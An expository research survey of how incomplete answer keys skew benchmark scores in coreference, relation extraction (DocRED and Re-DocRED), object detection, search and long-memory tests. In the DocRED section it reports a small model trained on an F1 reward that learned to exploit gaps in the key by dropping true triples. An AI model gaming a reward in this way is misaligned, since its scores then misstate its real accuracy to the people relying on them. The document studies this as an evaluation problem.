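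The mention counts reflect ECB+'s partial annotation. An ECB+ article averages 643 tokens and 15 marked mentions, or 2.4 mentions per 100 tokens. NIdent, a corpus of terrorism news in the same collection, has 26 per 100. A system that marked every event and participant in an ECB+ article would get false positives throughout the text unless it were scored only on the annotated sentences.

The gaps are even larger in HyperCoref, which was built automatically from hyperlinks in news articles. In the subset that uCDCR includes, an average article has 727 tokens and 1.5 mentions. These annotations can be used to test whether a system connects the given mentions correctly, but not whether it finds mentions, because they omit nearly everything else that a good system would mark.

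Cross-document corpora also limit which documents annotators compare. ECB+ has 43 topics, each covering similar events, and 86 subtopics, each grouping the articles on one event. Only 67 of its chains span more than one subtopic, and in six of the other corpora no chain does.

If a corpus has no chains that cross subtopics, the subtopics may share no people or events, or nobody may have looked for them. CEREC, a corpus of email threads, has none because uCDCR treats each thread as a subtopic and includes the thread's name in every chain label, so a person who writes in two threads always has two chains. Such boundaries can hide a lot of coreference. In FCC-T, a corpus of football reports whose annotators did link across subtopics, 252 of the 469 chains cross a boundary, and those chains contain 93% of the mentions. Anyone who joins documents from different subtopics should therefore check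 whether the annotators compared them.

Converting corpora to a common format can itself create gaps in the annotation. uCDCR re-tokenized the texts and recovered between 96.8% and 100% of the original mentions, depending on the corpus. In one variant of ECB+, GPT-4 had rewritten event phrases as metaphors, so that "killing" became "snuffing out the flame of life". The rewriting sometimes also changed the words for a person or place in the same sentence, and uCDCR left out those mentions because it could not locate the original phrase. The sentence can still refer to that person or place, so a system that marks the new phrase gets a false positive. The common format makes these corpora easier to compare, but the uCDCR paper acknowledges that it cannot repair under-annotation in the originals.

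### Two sets of rules for one text

Texts that people annotated twice give the clearest evidence that guidelines shape the answer key. NP4E and NIdent cover almost the same 94 news articles. Without singletons, the NP4E key has 6,559 mentions in 667 chains, and the NIdent key has 11,713 mentions in 1,188 chains. The difference is partly because NIdent's annotators also recorded near-identity, where two phrases refer to almost the same thing. An output that matched one key perfectly would lose many points on the other, even if neither key contained a mistake.

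The two French corpora from the first section are a similar case. Novák and colleagues note that the French LitBank consists mainly of excerpts from novels in Democrat. Training data that combines both therefore contains similar passages, some of them probably identical, under two annotation schemes, one covering all referring expressions and the other only selected types.

This is why the small model that Bourgois and colleagues trained marked too few mentions for one key and too many for the other. The same pattern held across the 27 corpora. Their keys have between 8 and 38 mentions per 100 tokens, and the model's output tended towards the average.

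They then continued training separately on each corpus, producing 27 adapters (small sets of extra weights). This raised the average CoNLL F1 from 54.4 to 61.4. A single adapter given a similar amount of extra training on all the corpora together reached 60.2, so most of the gain came from more training and only about a point from adapting to each corpus's annotation rules.

Conflicting guidelines do not always confuse a model this much. The system that won the contest, described in *CorPipe at CRAC 2026* (Straka, 2026), was trained on all the corpora without any indication of which corpus a text came from. Its ensemble scored 73.4 on Democrat and 82.5 on the French LitBank, while the final system of Bourgois and colleagues, which has an adapter for each corpus, scored 74.5 and 80.2. A strong model can apparently infer much of a corpus's rules from the text. That helps its score, but it also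 means the model has learned to leave out true links and mentions where the answer key usually lacks them.

Annotation rules can also require more links than a reader would expect. The annotators of FantasyCoref, a corpus of English fantasy tales, took the point of view of a writer who knows the whole story, so a character who turns into an animal stays in one chain even if the other characters do not recognise it. A system that follows what a reader knows at each point would miss some of these links.

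### Joined texts and the unmeasured cost

Each document in CEREC joins several emails by different people into one thread. Annotators linked mentions across the whole thread, including the sender and recipient lines, and matched "I" in one email to "you" in the reply when both meant the same person. The answer key therefore has no systematic gaps where emails within a thread meet. Annotators can avoid such gaps if they see the joined text.

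The contest corpora include no clear example of the opposite case, in which the makers joined separate texts without adding links. The descriptions of the five corpora that entered CorefUD in 2026 mention excerpts and split conversations, but no joined documents. The documented risk in coreference corpora comes mostly from split parts that a later user may rejoin, and from windows such as PROIEL's, which omit links inside a single document.

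Nobody appears to have measured how many points a system loses to the limits in PDTSC, PROIEL or ECB+. The closest evidence is a setting in the system that won the contest in both 2025 and 2026. In *CorPipe at CRAC 2025* (Straka, 2025), the system read up to 2,560 tokens at a time during testing, except on the two PROIEL corpora, where it read 512. The longer input helped on the other corpora. Reducing it to 512 tokens lowered the score of a mid-sized version by 2.5 points on average over all 22 corpora of that year, with drops of 4.8 on LitBank and 4.6 on a Russian corpus.

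Straka gives no reason for the exception. More context may have led the system to make distant links that the PROIEL key lacks, which lowered its score. Or it may have brought no benefit, because almost every link in the key is short. The score on PROIEL with 2,560 tokens would help decide between these explanations. Even a clear drop would not show how much of the loss was due to the window, since some of the additional links would be wrong, and people would have to read the passages to find out which.

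## Re-annotating coreference: adding the links across the parts

The most direct way to measure how missing links affect scores is to add them and score the systems again. Shridhar and colleagues added these links to the split documents in the English section of OntoNotes to make LongtoNotes.

### Which earlier chain does this one continue?

OntoNotes already had the mentions and the chains within each part, so the annotators only had to decide which chains in different parts refer to the same thing. Their tool displayed the earlier parts of a document with the mentions coloured by chain, and showed the next part below with one chain highlighted. The annotator picked the earlier chain that the highlighted one continues, or marked it as new. In the reports about Clara Voss, a single answer linking Thursday's chain to Monday's would supply all six missing pairs.

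Three English majors in India did the work in 400 hours. They first practised on about 5% of the documents until they agreed with the researchers on over 95% of the decisions. All three then annotated a tenth of the documents and settled disagreements by majority vote, while a single annotator handled each of the others. The 90% agreement mentioned earlier is an average. Pairs of annotators agreed on 98% or 99% of the decisions in telephone conversations but only 87% to 91% in broadcast conversations, which are the longest documents and offer the most chains to choose from. The new key therefore probably contains some wrong links and still lacks some true ones.

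LongtoNotes merges the 3,493 documents of OntoNotes into 2,415, which raises their mean length from 466 to 674 tokens. More than half of the original documents are short news texts that had never been split, so the mean understates the change. The 283 documents that the annotators put back together average 2,615 tokens. The longest gap between a mention and the previous one in its chain is 4,885 tokens in OntoNotes and 11,473 in LongtoNotes, where 178 mentions have a gap of more than 5,000.

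### How many links were missing

The published counts of parts, documents and chains show roughly how many chains the annotators merged. Rejoining the parts without adding links would have left each document with as many chains as its parts had in total.

| Type of text | Parts in OntoNotes | Documents in LongtoNotes | Chains per document, parts rejoined without links | Chains per document, with links |
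|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast conversation | 397 | 50 | about 111 | 85 |
| Magazine | 494 | 78 | about 51 | 41 |
| Telephone conversation | 142 | 48 | about 50 | 44 |
| Web | 222 | 109 | about 35 | 31 |
| Bible | 369 | 261 | about 28 | 27 |

An average broadcast conversation has 519 mentions in 111 chains, 26 of which continue an earlier chain. A flawless system would therefore output 85 chains and lose points on the key without the added links. On MUC, its output contains 519 − 85 = 434 links and the key has 519 − 111 = 408 of them, so precision is 0.94 and F1 is 0.97. On CEAF-e, its 85 chains can match at most 85 of the key's 111, which limits F1 to 2 × 85 / (85 + 111), or 0.87. On B-cubed, each continuation removes the credit for at least two mentions, because the shortest chains in OntoNotes have two mentions and merging two of these halves the credit for all four. Precision is then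 at most 1 − 52/519, or 0.90, and F1 is at most 0.95.

A flawless system would therefore score a CoNLL F1 of at most 0.93, losing at least 7 points out of 100, or at least 6 if we allow for rounding in the published counts. The real loss would probably be larger, because the host and guests, who recur throughout a talk show, have the most mentions. Four people who each appear in all eight parts would produce 28 continuations, close to the 26 in the data. If those four accounted for 30% of the mentions, the loss would be about 12 points.

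### Filling the gaps by machine

Shridhar and colleagues also tried to replace the annotators with two existing methods. A simple program merged two chains if a noun in one matched a mention in the other, and it scored 61 CoNLL F1 against the annotators' key. A rule-based system from Stanford University scored 69. They concluded that the links needed human annotation.

They compare these CoNLL F1 scores with the annotators' agreement of over 90%, but that figure is the share of identical decisions, which is a different scale. A better baseline would be the score for leaving all the chains unmerged, which they don't report. F1 stays the same when the key and the answer are swapped, so the estimate above also applies here, and the unmerged chains would probably score in the high 80s. If so, both programs made the key worse than leaving the chains unmerged, because they merged many chains that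 belong to different people or things. That would be a stronger argument for human annotation than the one in the paper.

Newer systems merge chains better. In *xCoRe*, Martinelli, Gatti and Navigli (2025) describe a system that automates what the LongtoNotes annotators did by hand. It cuts a long text into windows, builds chains within each window, and then estimates whether each pair of chains from different windows refers to the same entity. To test this last step alone, they gave the system the correct chains within each window. It scored 92.3 on LitBank excerpts cut into four windows, but only 62.7 on George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, which has about 35,000 tokens. A key completed this way would be fairly good for short texts and poor for whole books.

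The annotators' key also misses some mentions. OntoNotes leaves out singletons, so a person mentioned only once in a part has no chain there to link to their chain in another part. Shridhar and colleagues checked 500 mentions from ten parts of three documents and found 17 such cases. They give the share as about 0.03%, but 17 of 500 is 3.4%. They left these mentions out because finding them would have meant labelling over 50% more mentions per document. If 3.4% of the mentions that belong in chains are missing, a perfect system could still reach an F1 of about 0.98 in finding mentions, so the remaining gap is small.

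### Scores on the merged texts

Shridhar and colleagues then tested a rule-based system and three neural models. The span-based model compares stretches of text and reads segments of 384 tokens. The token-level model can read up to 4,096 tokens at once. The memory model reads the text in short segments and keeps a limited number of entities in memory. The table gives each system's CoNLL F1 on the OntoNotes test set and on the merged documents only.

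| System | OntoNotes | Merged documents | Merged documents, after training on LongtoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 58.6 | 52.7 | – |
| Span-based | 77.4 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| Token-level | 80.4 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| Memory | 76.4 | 68.2 | 70.2 |

The systems rank in the same order on both sets, but the token-level model's lead over the memory model grew from 4.0 to 11.6 points. OntoNotes scores therefore missed most of the difference between these two designs on long texts.

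Reading length had a similar effect. On magazine articles, a token-level model trained on LongtoNotes scored 1.5 points higher on the merged documents when it read 4,096 tokens at a time instead of 384. When the same articles were split into parts, the longer reading length lowered its score by 0.7 points. A developer with only OntoNotes to test on would have chosen the shorter length. On the Bible texts, where merging added little length, the reading length made almost no difference.

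Shridhar and colleagues say that such differences appear only on LongtoNotes, but their results support this better for reading length than for the other settings. Doubling the number of entities that the memory model can keep added 0.8 points on LongtoNotes but also 0.4 on OntoNotes. Training on the merged texts raised the span-based model's score by about a point on documents of over 2,000 tokens and lowered it by 0.6 on shorter ones.

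These experiments do not show how much the missing links affect scores, because merging changed the text and the key together. Long texts are harder even with a perfect key, and the OntoNotes test set also includes news texts that the merged set leaves out. The memory model's drop of 8.2 points combines all these effects.

### Whole novels

Even the merged broadcast conversations average only about 4,000 tokens, while a novel often has 100,000. Annotating a whole novel in one pass avoids having to join parts afterwards, and several groups have recently built corpora this way. Tong and Wang (2025), in *NovelCR*, criticise existing datasets for being small or for limiting coreference to short stretches of text. Their corpus has 148,000 mentions in English and 311,000 in Chinese. Over 80% of its coreferent pairs span three or more sentences, though three sentences is still a short distance in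 a novel.

In *BookCoref*, Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that annotates complete books automatically. Their benchmark has 50 such books for training and development and three manually annotated texts for testing, which average about 76,000 tokens. The annotations cover only characters, which makes mentions easier to find but brings back the problem of unannotated categories.

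In *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, Bourgois and Poibeau annotated the characters in three French novels, Prévost's *Manon Lescaut*, George Sand's *Indiana* and Delly's *Dans les ruines*, 285,176 tokens in all. A program found the mentions, and an annotator corrected them and assigned each to a character. This took around 40 hours per 100,000 tokens. The LongtoNotes annotators needed about 54 hours per 100,000 tokens of merged text just to connect existing chains, although they covered all kinds of entities and annotated a tenth of the documents three times. Annotating a long text whole therefore doesn't necessarily take longer than linking the parts of a split one, at least if only characters are annotated.

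The longest chain in the three novels has 4,932 mentions, and one character's mentions span 115,369 tokens. To measure the effect of length, Bourgois and Poibeau cut the novels and a set of shorter French texts into samples of equal length and scored each sample separately. Their system's CoNLL F1 was 68.1 on samples of about 3,600 tokens and 59.3 on samples of 37,000. The MUC score rose from 88.3 to 92.8, while B-cubed fell from 68.8 to 52.4 and CEAF-e from 47.2 to 32.9. Only long texts can supply long samples, so the set of texts also changed, and not all of the drop is due to length. Still, scores on short pieces overstate how well a system follows characters through a whole book.

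Part of the drop on CEAF-e may come from the answer key, because human annotators also agree least on this metric. Agreement between the novels' annotators averages 86.4, with 96.4 on MUC, 91.0 on B-cubed and only 71.7 on CEAF-e. Bourgois and Poibeau attribute the low CEAF-e figure partly to different decisions about long chains.

Their system also links two names throughout a book if its decisions on nearby mentions show that they refer to the same person, as with "Sir Ralph Brown" and "Raphael". This made almost no difference in texts of under 2,000 tokens and added about 3 points in longer ones. On a novel with a separate answer key for each chapter, it would lower the system's score.

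The systems that do best on excerpts are not always the best on books. On LitBank's excerpts, xCoRe scored 78.2, Maverick 78.0 and Longdoc 77.2. On BookCoref's books, Longdoc led with 67.0, followed by xCoRe with 63.0 and Maverick with 61.0. The training data also differed, so length is not the only possible reason for the change in ranking. Martinelli, Gatti and Navigli read a sample of the outputs and found that xCoRe sometimes split long chains, whereas Longdoc sometimes merged different characters. On average, Longdoc returned 14 chains per book and xCoRe returned 45.

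CoNLL F1 penalises the splits more than the mergers here because the key links each character's mentions through the whole book. If the key's links stopped at chapter boundaries, Longdoc would lose more points for its long chains and xCoRe would lose fewer for its splits, at least where they fell near a boundary. Which kind of error CoNLL F1 penalises more therefore depends partly on where the annotators stopped linking.

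### Long-range chains in the 2026 contest

The organisers of the 2026 contest added corpora with long texts to test this ability in several languages. Novák and colleagues scored each test document separately, ordered the documents by the 95th-percentile range of their chains, and averaged each system's scores over a sliding window of 50,000 tokens.

Two language-model systems with almost the same overall score performed very differently in this analysis. LLM-LatticeNLP, which Bourgois and colleagues built with an adapter for each corpus, had an overall CoNLL F1 of 74.3, and LLM-UWB, from the University of West Bohemia, had 73.8. Both teams relied mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. LLM-UWB did slightly better on documents with mid-range chains, and the two were about equal at ranges of 1,000 to 2,000 words. On documents with the longest ranges, LLM-UWB's score fell by roughly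 15 points, while LLM-LatticeNLP's held steady and was the best of all systems.

The results by corpus suggest a reason. LLM-UWB read most documents whole, but it moved an overlapping window through the texts of four corpora to reduce computation. Three of these corpora have the longest ranges in the collection, and the fourth is CorefLat, whose key is damaged.

| Corpus | 95th-percentile range in words | How LLM-UWB read it | LLM-UWB | LLM-LatticeNLP |
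|---|---|---|---|---|
| English LitBank | 1,939 | Whole | 84.6 | 85.4 |
| French ANCOR | 2,073 | Whole | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| English FantasyCoref | 2,087 | Whole | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| French Democrat | 7,440 | Window | 66.7 | 74.5 |
| Dutch OpenBoek | 8,708 | Window | 66.1 | 77.4 |
| French LitBank | 11,583 | Window | 60.5 | 80.2 |

The drop coincides with the change in reading method, so it may come from the window rather than the length of the chains. A window alone does not explain it, however, because LLM-LatticeNLP read every text six sentences at a time. How a system carries its chains from one window to the next probably matters more. On the French LitBank, the 95th-percentile range of LLM-UWB's chains was 9,370 words, compared with 4,435 in the test key, so the system apparently linked many distant mentions that the annotators had kept apart.

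A system can score well on these texts without finding the long chains. LLM-LatticeNLP had the best score on OpenBoek, but its chains had a 95th-percentile range of 502 words, compared with 4,183 in the key. Novák and colleagues caution that documents with long-range chains also contain many short ones, which affect the score, and that language, genre and annotation rules also vary. They tried to design a measure for long chains only but abandoned it because a predicted chain slightly below the length threshold would count as entirely missing.

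### The same output against two keys

None of these studies scored the same outputs against both versions of a key, with and without the links across the parts. Only that comparison would show directly how much the missing links lower actual systems' scores.

Martinelli, Gatti and Navigli ran a similar experiment, but with a complete answer key and links missing from the system's output. They cut LitBank excerpts into windows and ran xCoRe with and without its merging step. Without that step, the output had no links between windows.

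| Windows per excerpt | Chains left unmerged | Chains merged by xCoRe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 72.4 | 77.6 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 77.1 | 19.8 |
| 8 | 39.8 | 74.9 | 35.1 |
| 20 | 27.1 | 72.4 | 45.3 |

F1 is symmetric, so an otherwise perfect system would lose as much by making all the links across the parts when the key lacks them as by missing them when the key is complete. xCoRe also makes other errors, so the table gives only a rough idea of the loss. As in the calculation, the number of pieces has a large effect. With two windows, the difference is far below the worst case of 32 points for two documents about one person, because many entities in an excerpt appear in only one half.

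The loss also depends on how much the pieces have in common. Splitting LitBank excerpts into eight windows lowered the score by 35 points, whereas the estimated loss above for a broadcast conversation in eight parts was at least 7 points and plausibly 12. LitBank covers few kinds of entity besides characters, and the same characters recur throughout an excerpt. Its windows are also only about 250 tokens long, so each chain breaks more often.

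For separate documents, the best evidence comes from the same experiment on the news articles of ECB+. With two articles per topic, xCoRe scored 50.1 with merging and 29.8 without. With all the articles, it scored 40.3 and 11.8. The two versions differed by 3 points even on single articles, where there is nothing to merge, so small differences mean little. The scoring also leaves out singletons, so if two articles each mention a person once, a system that does not merge gets no credit for that person, which widens the difference. The loss from not merging would be much smaller for articles from different topics.

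The token-level model beat the memory model by 11.6 points on the merged documents. That lead would probably shrink if the scorer used the unlinked key, since part of it presumably came from distant links, but it is unknown whether the order of the two models would change. Shridhar and colleagues kept the parts of each document in the same training, development or test set and planned to release scripts that convert OntoNotes into LongtoNotes. Anyone with both corpora could test this without new annotation by running a model once on the merged texts and scoring its output against both the annotators' key and a copy in which the chains of each part stay separate.

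## Incomplete keys in relation extraction, object detection, search and long-context tests

Researchers in relation extraction and object detection have scored the same outputs against an incomplete key and a more complete one, a comparison the coreference studies lack. Answer keys for search and long-context reading tests have similar gaps, though the evidence there is thinner.

### Relation extraction: the DocRED benchmark

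Relation extraction systems read a text and return facts as triples, each with two entities and the relation between them, such as (*I Knew You Were Trouble*, producer, Max Martin). DocRED, a widely used benchmark from 2019, consists of 5,053 Wikipedia articles. An average article has 19.5 entities, which form about 390 ordered pairs. With 96 types of relation, each article has about 38,000 possible triples, far more than annotators could check.

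DocRED therefore took its candidate relations from two sources. Wikidata, a public database of facts, supplied about 20 per article, and a relation extraction model supplied about 8. Annotators read the article and deleted the wrong candidates, which left 12.5 on average. The candidates did not include true relations that both sources had missed. The article on the Taylor Swift song above credits the production to Max Martin and Shellback, but the key names only Martin because Wikidata did not list Shellback as a producer. A system that returns both producers gets a false positive for Shellback.

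Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting DocRED*, extended the key for 4,053 of the articles. They trained three newer models on about three quarters of the articles, had them propose triples for the rest, and rotated until every article had proposals. Two annotators checked each proposal against the text, and a third settled disagreements. Annotators accepted 79% of the proposals. The 1,000 articles used for evaluation went through a second round with models trained on the improved key, and annotators accepted 43% of those proposals. The researchers then added triples that follow from others by rule. For example, if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling.

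The result, Re-DocRED, has 34.7 triples per evaluation article instead of 12.3. Annotators' checks added 15.7 and the rules added 6.7. The old key was therefore missing about 65% of the true triples, and by the earlier formula for missing items, a perfect system would have had an F1 of only 0.52 on it. KD-DocRE, the best model that Tan and colleagues tested, scored 0.64 on the same key, so the triples it missed must partly coincide with those missing from the key, as its scores on both keys confirm.

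| Trained on | Scored against | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocRED | DocRED | 64.6 | 63.5 | 64.1 |
| DocRED | Re-DocRED | 92.1 | 32.1 | 47.6 |
| Re-DocRED | Re-DocRED | 89.8 | 69.4 | 78.3 |

The rows may cover different parts of the evaluation articles, but the precision and recall in each of the first two rows imply that the model returned about 12 triples per article, as many as the old key contains. Of these triples, 35% counted as errors on the old key but only 8% on the new one, so more than three quarters of the supposed errors were correct answers. The new key also showed that the model missed two thirds of the true relations. Completing the key lowered the model's F1 by 16 points, because the loss in recall outweighed the gain in precision.

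Training on the new key then raised the score to 78.3. The old training articles had the same gaps as the test articles, so the model had learned to treat many true relations as absent. Tan and colleagues partly prevented this without new annotation by training on only a random tenth of the pairs labelled as unrelated, so that the model saw fewer wrongly labelled examples. This raised F1 on the new key from 47.6 to 62.4. The model then returned about 23 triples per article, at least 11 of which would have counted as errors on the old key even if they were correct.

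All four models that Tan and colleagues compared gained between 13.6 and 14.4 points when trained and tested on the new data, and their ranking did not change. This suggests the old ranking was sound for models that had all learned from the same incomplete annotations. It does not show whether the old ranking would be sound for systems that were not trained on those annotations, or that differ in how many triples they return.

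### Language models on the two DocRED keys

*When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (Sun, 2026) tested such systems. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 extracted triples from 998 DocRED articles under eight configurations, and Sun scored each output against both keys. The model answered once in the simplest configuration. In Self-Refine, Reflexion and Chain-of-Verification, it reviewed and revised its own answer without outside help. In the configurations with rule feedback, a program checked the triples against rules such as "if A is B's spouse, B is A's spouse", and the model revised its answer to fit. The table gives the F1 values, with ranks in brackets.

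| Configuration | DocRED | Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 32.9 (1) | 27.2 (5) |
| Reflexion | 32.7 (2) | 27.7 (4) |
| Rules in the prompt only | 30.4 (3) | 28.8 (2) |
| Single answer | 29.8 (4) | 28.6 (3) |
| Rule feedback | 29.4 (5) | 29.6 (1) |
| Chain-of-Verification | 28.7 (6) | 25.6 (6) |
| Rule feedback with written reasoning | 27.4 (7) | 24.9 (7) |
| Written reasoning only | 26.5 (8) | 24.6 (8) |

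Nine of the 28 pairs of configurations changed order, though GPT-5.2's answers were identical. The new winner's 1.9-point lead over Reflexion is statistically significant. Its leads over the single answer and the prompt with rules are about a point or less and are not significant after Sun's correction for multiple comparisons.

The cause is how each method changes the list of triples. Self-Refine deleted 6,942 of the model's triples while revising, of which 14% were true according to the old key and 31% according to the new one. Deleting true triples barely hurt the score when the key did not contain them, so the revision step raised the score by 2.7 points on DocRED but lowered it by 1.7 on Re-DocRED. Nearly half of the 2.7-point gain came instead from a reduction in names that the scorer could not match to any entity. Rule feedback mostly added triples. Of the additions that the feedback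 had suggested, 14% were true according to the old key and 43% according to the new one.

A model can also learn to exploit the gaps during training. Sun trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that depended mainly on F1 against the DocRED key. The training raised the model's score by 2.5 points against that key but lowered it by 0.5 points against Re-DocRED, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The trained model returned 18% fewer triples, and about a fifth of those it dropped were true relations missing from DocRED.

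Re-DocRED might favour rule-based methods, since Tan and colleagues used rules to add some of its triples. Sun checked this and found that his own ten rules could derive only 6.8% of the 22,754 triples added to these articles. He also repeated the test on DWIE, a corpus with nearly complete annotations, and the results agreed with those on Re-DocRED. On DWIE, 48% of the triples that Self-Refine deleted were true, and revising lowered its score by 2.6 points. A smaller problem is that Re-DocRED also corrects some entities, so not all of the change comes from the added relations.

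Lu, Zhu and Li (2026, *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*) also kept outputs fixed, but for two conventionally trained models on 498 DocRED articles. They measured how much worse each model does on relations that span several sentences than on relations within one sentence, a gap that researchers often report as a sign of ability. On the old key, the gap was 3.1 points larger for a model based on ATLOP than for P3M, a method for training on incomplete labels. On the new key, it was 0.5 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance, so P3M lost its clear advantage. The result does not settle how the published models compare, because the study used retrained versions, and even the released originals scored 3.6 to 10 points below their published results when run with their own code.

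Lu and colleagues recorded 13 reversals. Ten came from the choice of threshold above which a model reports a relation, and three came from changing the key. An incomplete key is therefore one of several evaluation choices that can change an ordering.

Re-DocRED is probably incomplete too, since annotators still accepted six triples per article in the second round. Sun mentions a further revision, Re²-DocRED, which uses a language model to add more. The old key is still in use. *Relation as a Prior* (2025), a paper on relation extraction with language models, reports results on both the old key and Re-DocRED.

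### Object detection: four keys re-annotated

Object detectors draw a box around each object in an image and name its class. The key consists of boxes drawn by people, and a detector's box that matches none of them counts as a false positive. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four widely used benchmarks, two of everyday scenes (COCO and Pascal VOC) and two of street scenes (KITTI and Cityscapes).

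They split the work into small tasks to find as many objects as possible. For each image and class, three annotators in turn marked every object with a dot, and each could see and add to the earlier dots. Two annotators then drew and checked a box for each dot, and at least eleven voted on its class. Annotators could mark doubtful objects because the votes would later decide which ones counted. For the Cityscapes training images, annotators kept the original boxes and only added missing objects.

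To measure completeness, three experts searched 600 images from each dataset, or 500 for Cityscapes, for visible objects without a box.

| Dataset | Boxes in the old key | Boxes in the new key | Objects missing from the old key | Objects missing from the new key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 41.5% | 11.6% |
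| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The experts found that COCO's key lacked 13% of the objects, but the new annotators enlarged it by 40%. COCO's annotators often drew one large box around a group of people or things, and the new annotators replaced it with a box for each one. The experts probably counted the members of such groups as already annotated, which would explain the difference.

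In KITTI's training images, 12,438 of the 17,371 missing boxes lie in regions that the dataset's makers had marked as "don't care". A scorer that follows the original rules ignores these regions and does not penalise a detector for finding a distant car there, so most of the gap is harmless. The rest of the missing objects are mostly small. If we count only objects at least 40 pixels high with at least 80% of the votes, the number of missing boxes falls from 22,710 to 961 on KITTI and from 16,219 to 2,685 on COCO.

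The new annotators also missed objects in their single pass, even with three people searching each image for each class. On COCO, 3,057 boxes appeared only in the old key, and reviewers judged two thirds of them valid. Adding the valid ones reduced the share of missing objects in the new COCO key from 6.1% to 3.6%.

### Detector scores before and after

Penquitt and colleagues then scored six detectors against both keys. RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN were trained on each dataset's original annotations. Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OWL-ViT accept any class name as text and were not trained on the KITTI or Cityscapes annotations. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, produces fewer false boxes and places its boxes more accurately. Each cell gives the score on the old key, then on the new one.

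| Dataset | Grounding DINO | RT-DETR | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN | YOLO-World | OWL-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 56.9 → 52.1 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 47.1 → 43.1 | 44.5 → 43.8 | 28.7 → 28.6 |
| Pascal VOC | 80.0 → 73.8 | 70.3 → 64.2 | 74.4 → 67.4 | 61.2 → 55.6 | 69.6 → 65.4 | 52.8 → 49.2 |
| KITTI | 29.2 → 39.4 | 78.5 → 27.3 | 74.7 → 26.7 | 65.3 → 26.7 | 19.9 → 24.4 | 9.3 → 9.6 |
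| Cityscapes | 34.2 → 43.8 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 35.9 → 41.0 | 24.1 → 30.4 | 11.6 → 13.8 |

On COCO and Pascal VOC, every detector scored lower on the more complete key. Some boxes that had counted as false positives became correct, but the detectors missed many of the newly annotated small objects, which had a larger effect on their scores. On Cityscapes, where the key changed least, every detector scored higher.

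Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, which fits COCO and Pascal VOC. Two of the 15 pairs of detectors changed order on COCO and one on Pascal VOC, all between detectors with similar scores. The rankings changed more on the street scenes. Grounding DINO rose from fourth to second on Cityscapes and from fourth to first on KITTI, where it had been 49 points behind RT-DETR.

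Missing objects cannot explain all of the change on KITTI. RT-DETR's score on large objects fell from 80.2 to 44.4, although the old key lacked few of them. On the same objects, Grounding DINO's score rose from 36.2 to 67.5. The new annotators probably followed different rules about classes or where a box ends, and the detectors trained on KITTI had learned the old rules. The fall from 78.5 to 27.3 thus reflects both a more complete key and a change in the task's definition, and the scores do not show how much each contributed.

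### Search: documents that nobody judged

A test collection for search contains documents, queries and judgements about which documents are relevant to each query. People cannot read a million documents for every query, so organisers usually pool the top results of several search systems and have people judge only those. The scorer treats every other document as irrelevant. DocRED's annotation works the same way, except that the candidates come from Wikidata and a model instead of search systems.

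Suppose a new system returns ten documents for a query and six are relevant, but two of those six were not in the pool. The scorer gives it a precision of 0.4 instead of 0.6. An older system that contributed to the pool and found five relevant documents gets its full 0.5 and ranks above it.

The loss is larger for systems unlike those that filled the pool. If keyword-matching systems filled the pool, a system that matches meaning will return relevant documents that share few words with the query, and many of them will be unjudged. The older keyword systems lose nothing, because people judged all their top results.

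In some search collections, people mark only one relevant passage per query. A common score for these is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first result marked relevant. If a system puts an unmarked passage with the right answer first and the marked passage second, it gets 0.5 instead of 1. A system that misses the unmarked passage and puts the marked one first gets 1.

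Researchers can estimate the size of this effect by removing from the key the relevant documents that only one contributing system found, then rescoring that system and comparing the two scores. This probably underestimates the effect for a new kind of system, because the rescored system usually resembles some of the other contributors.

Re-DocRED allows a rough comparison between models that contributed to the answer key and one that did not. Of the four models that Tan and colleagues tested, all but JEREX had supplied candidates for the new key. JEREX gained 13.6 points from the change of data, while the three contributors gained 14.2 to 14.4. When all four models had extra training on automatically labelled articles, JEREX gained 12.6 points and the others 13.7 to 14.0. A bias of about a point towards contributors would fit these numbers, but JEREX was also the weakest model from the start,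 which could explain the difference too. The difference did not affect JEREX's rank, since it trailed the others by at least 4 points on the new key.

### Chat histories with filler

Tests of long-context reading and of chatbot memory hide the evidence for an answer in a long text. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about things a user has told an assistant. For each question, a program joins the sessions that contain the evidence with filler sessions. Some of the filler comes from ShareGPT and UltraChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, and some is simulated from other facts about an invented user. The shorter version has about 40 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question, and the longer version has about 500 sessions.

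The key contains the answer and a list of the sessions with the evidence. It is correct only if nothing in the filler affects the answer. For the question "How many different doctors did I visit?", the answer in the key is three (a primary care physician, an ear, nose and throat specialist and a dermatologist). If the user mentions an appointment with a cardiologist in a filler session, the correct answer for the joined text is four, but a model gets the point only if it answers three.

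Joining causes this problem in almost the same way as in coreference. Different users wrote the ShareGPT conversations, but in the joined history every "I" refers to the same user, so whatever a stranger said about their own life becomes a fact about the person in the question. The test requires models to link these mentions across the joins, but the answer key is based only on the evidence sessions.

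Filler can also contradict the marked evidence, for example by giving a different date for the same trip. For the 30 questions about events that never happened, the model should reply that the history does not mention the event, but this reply is wrong if even one filler session mentions it.

Longer histories make all of this more likely. If one filler session in a thousand affected the answer to its question, about 4% of histories with 40 filler sessions would contain such a session, and 39% of those with 500. This rate is invented, but the share grows with length whatever the rate, so a builder who lengthens a test by adding filler has to check the filler more strictly.

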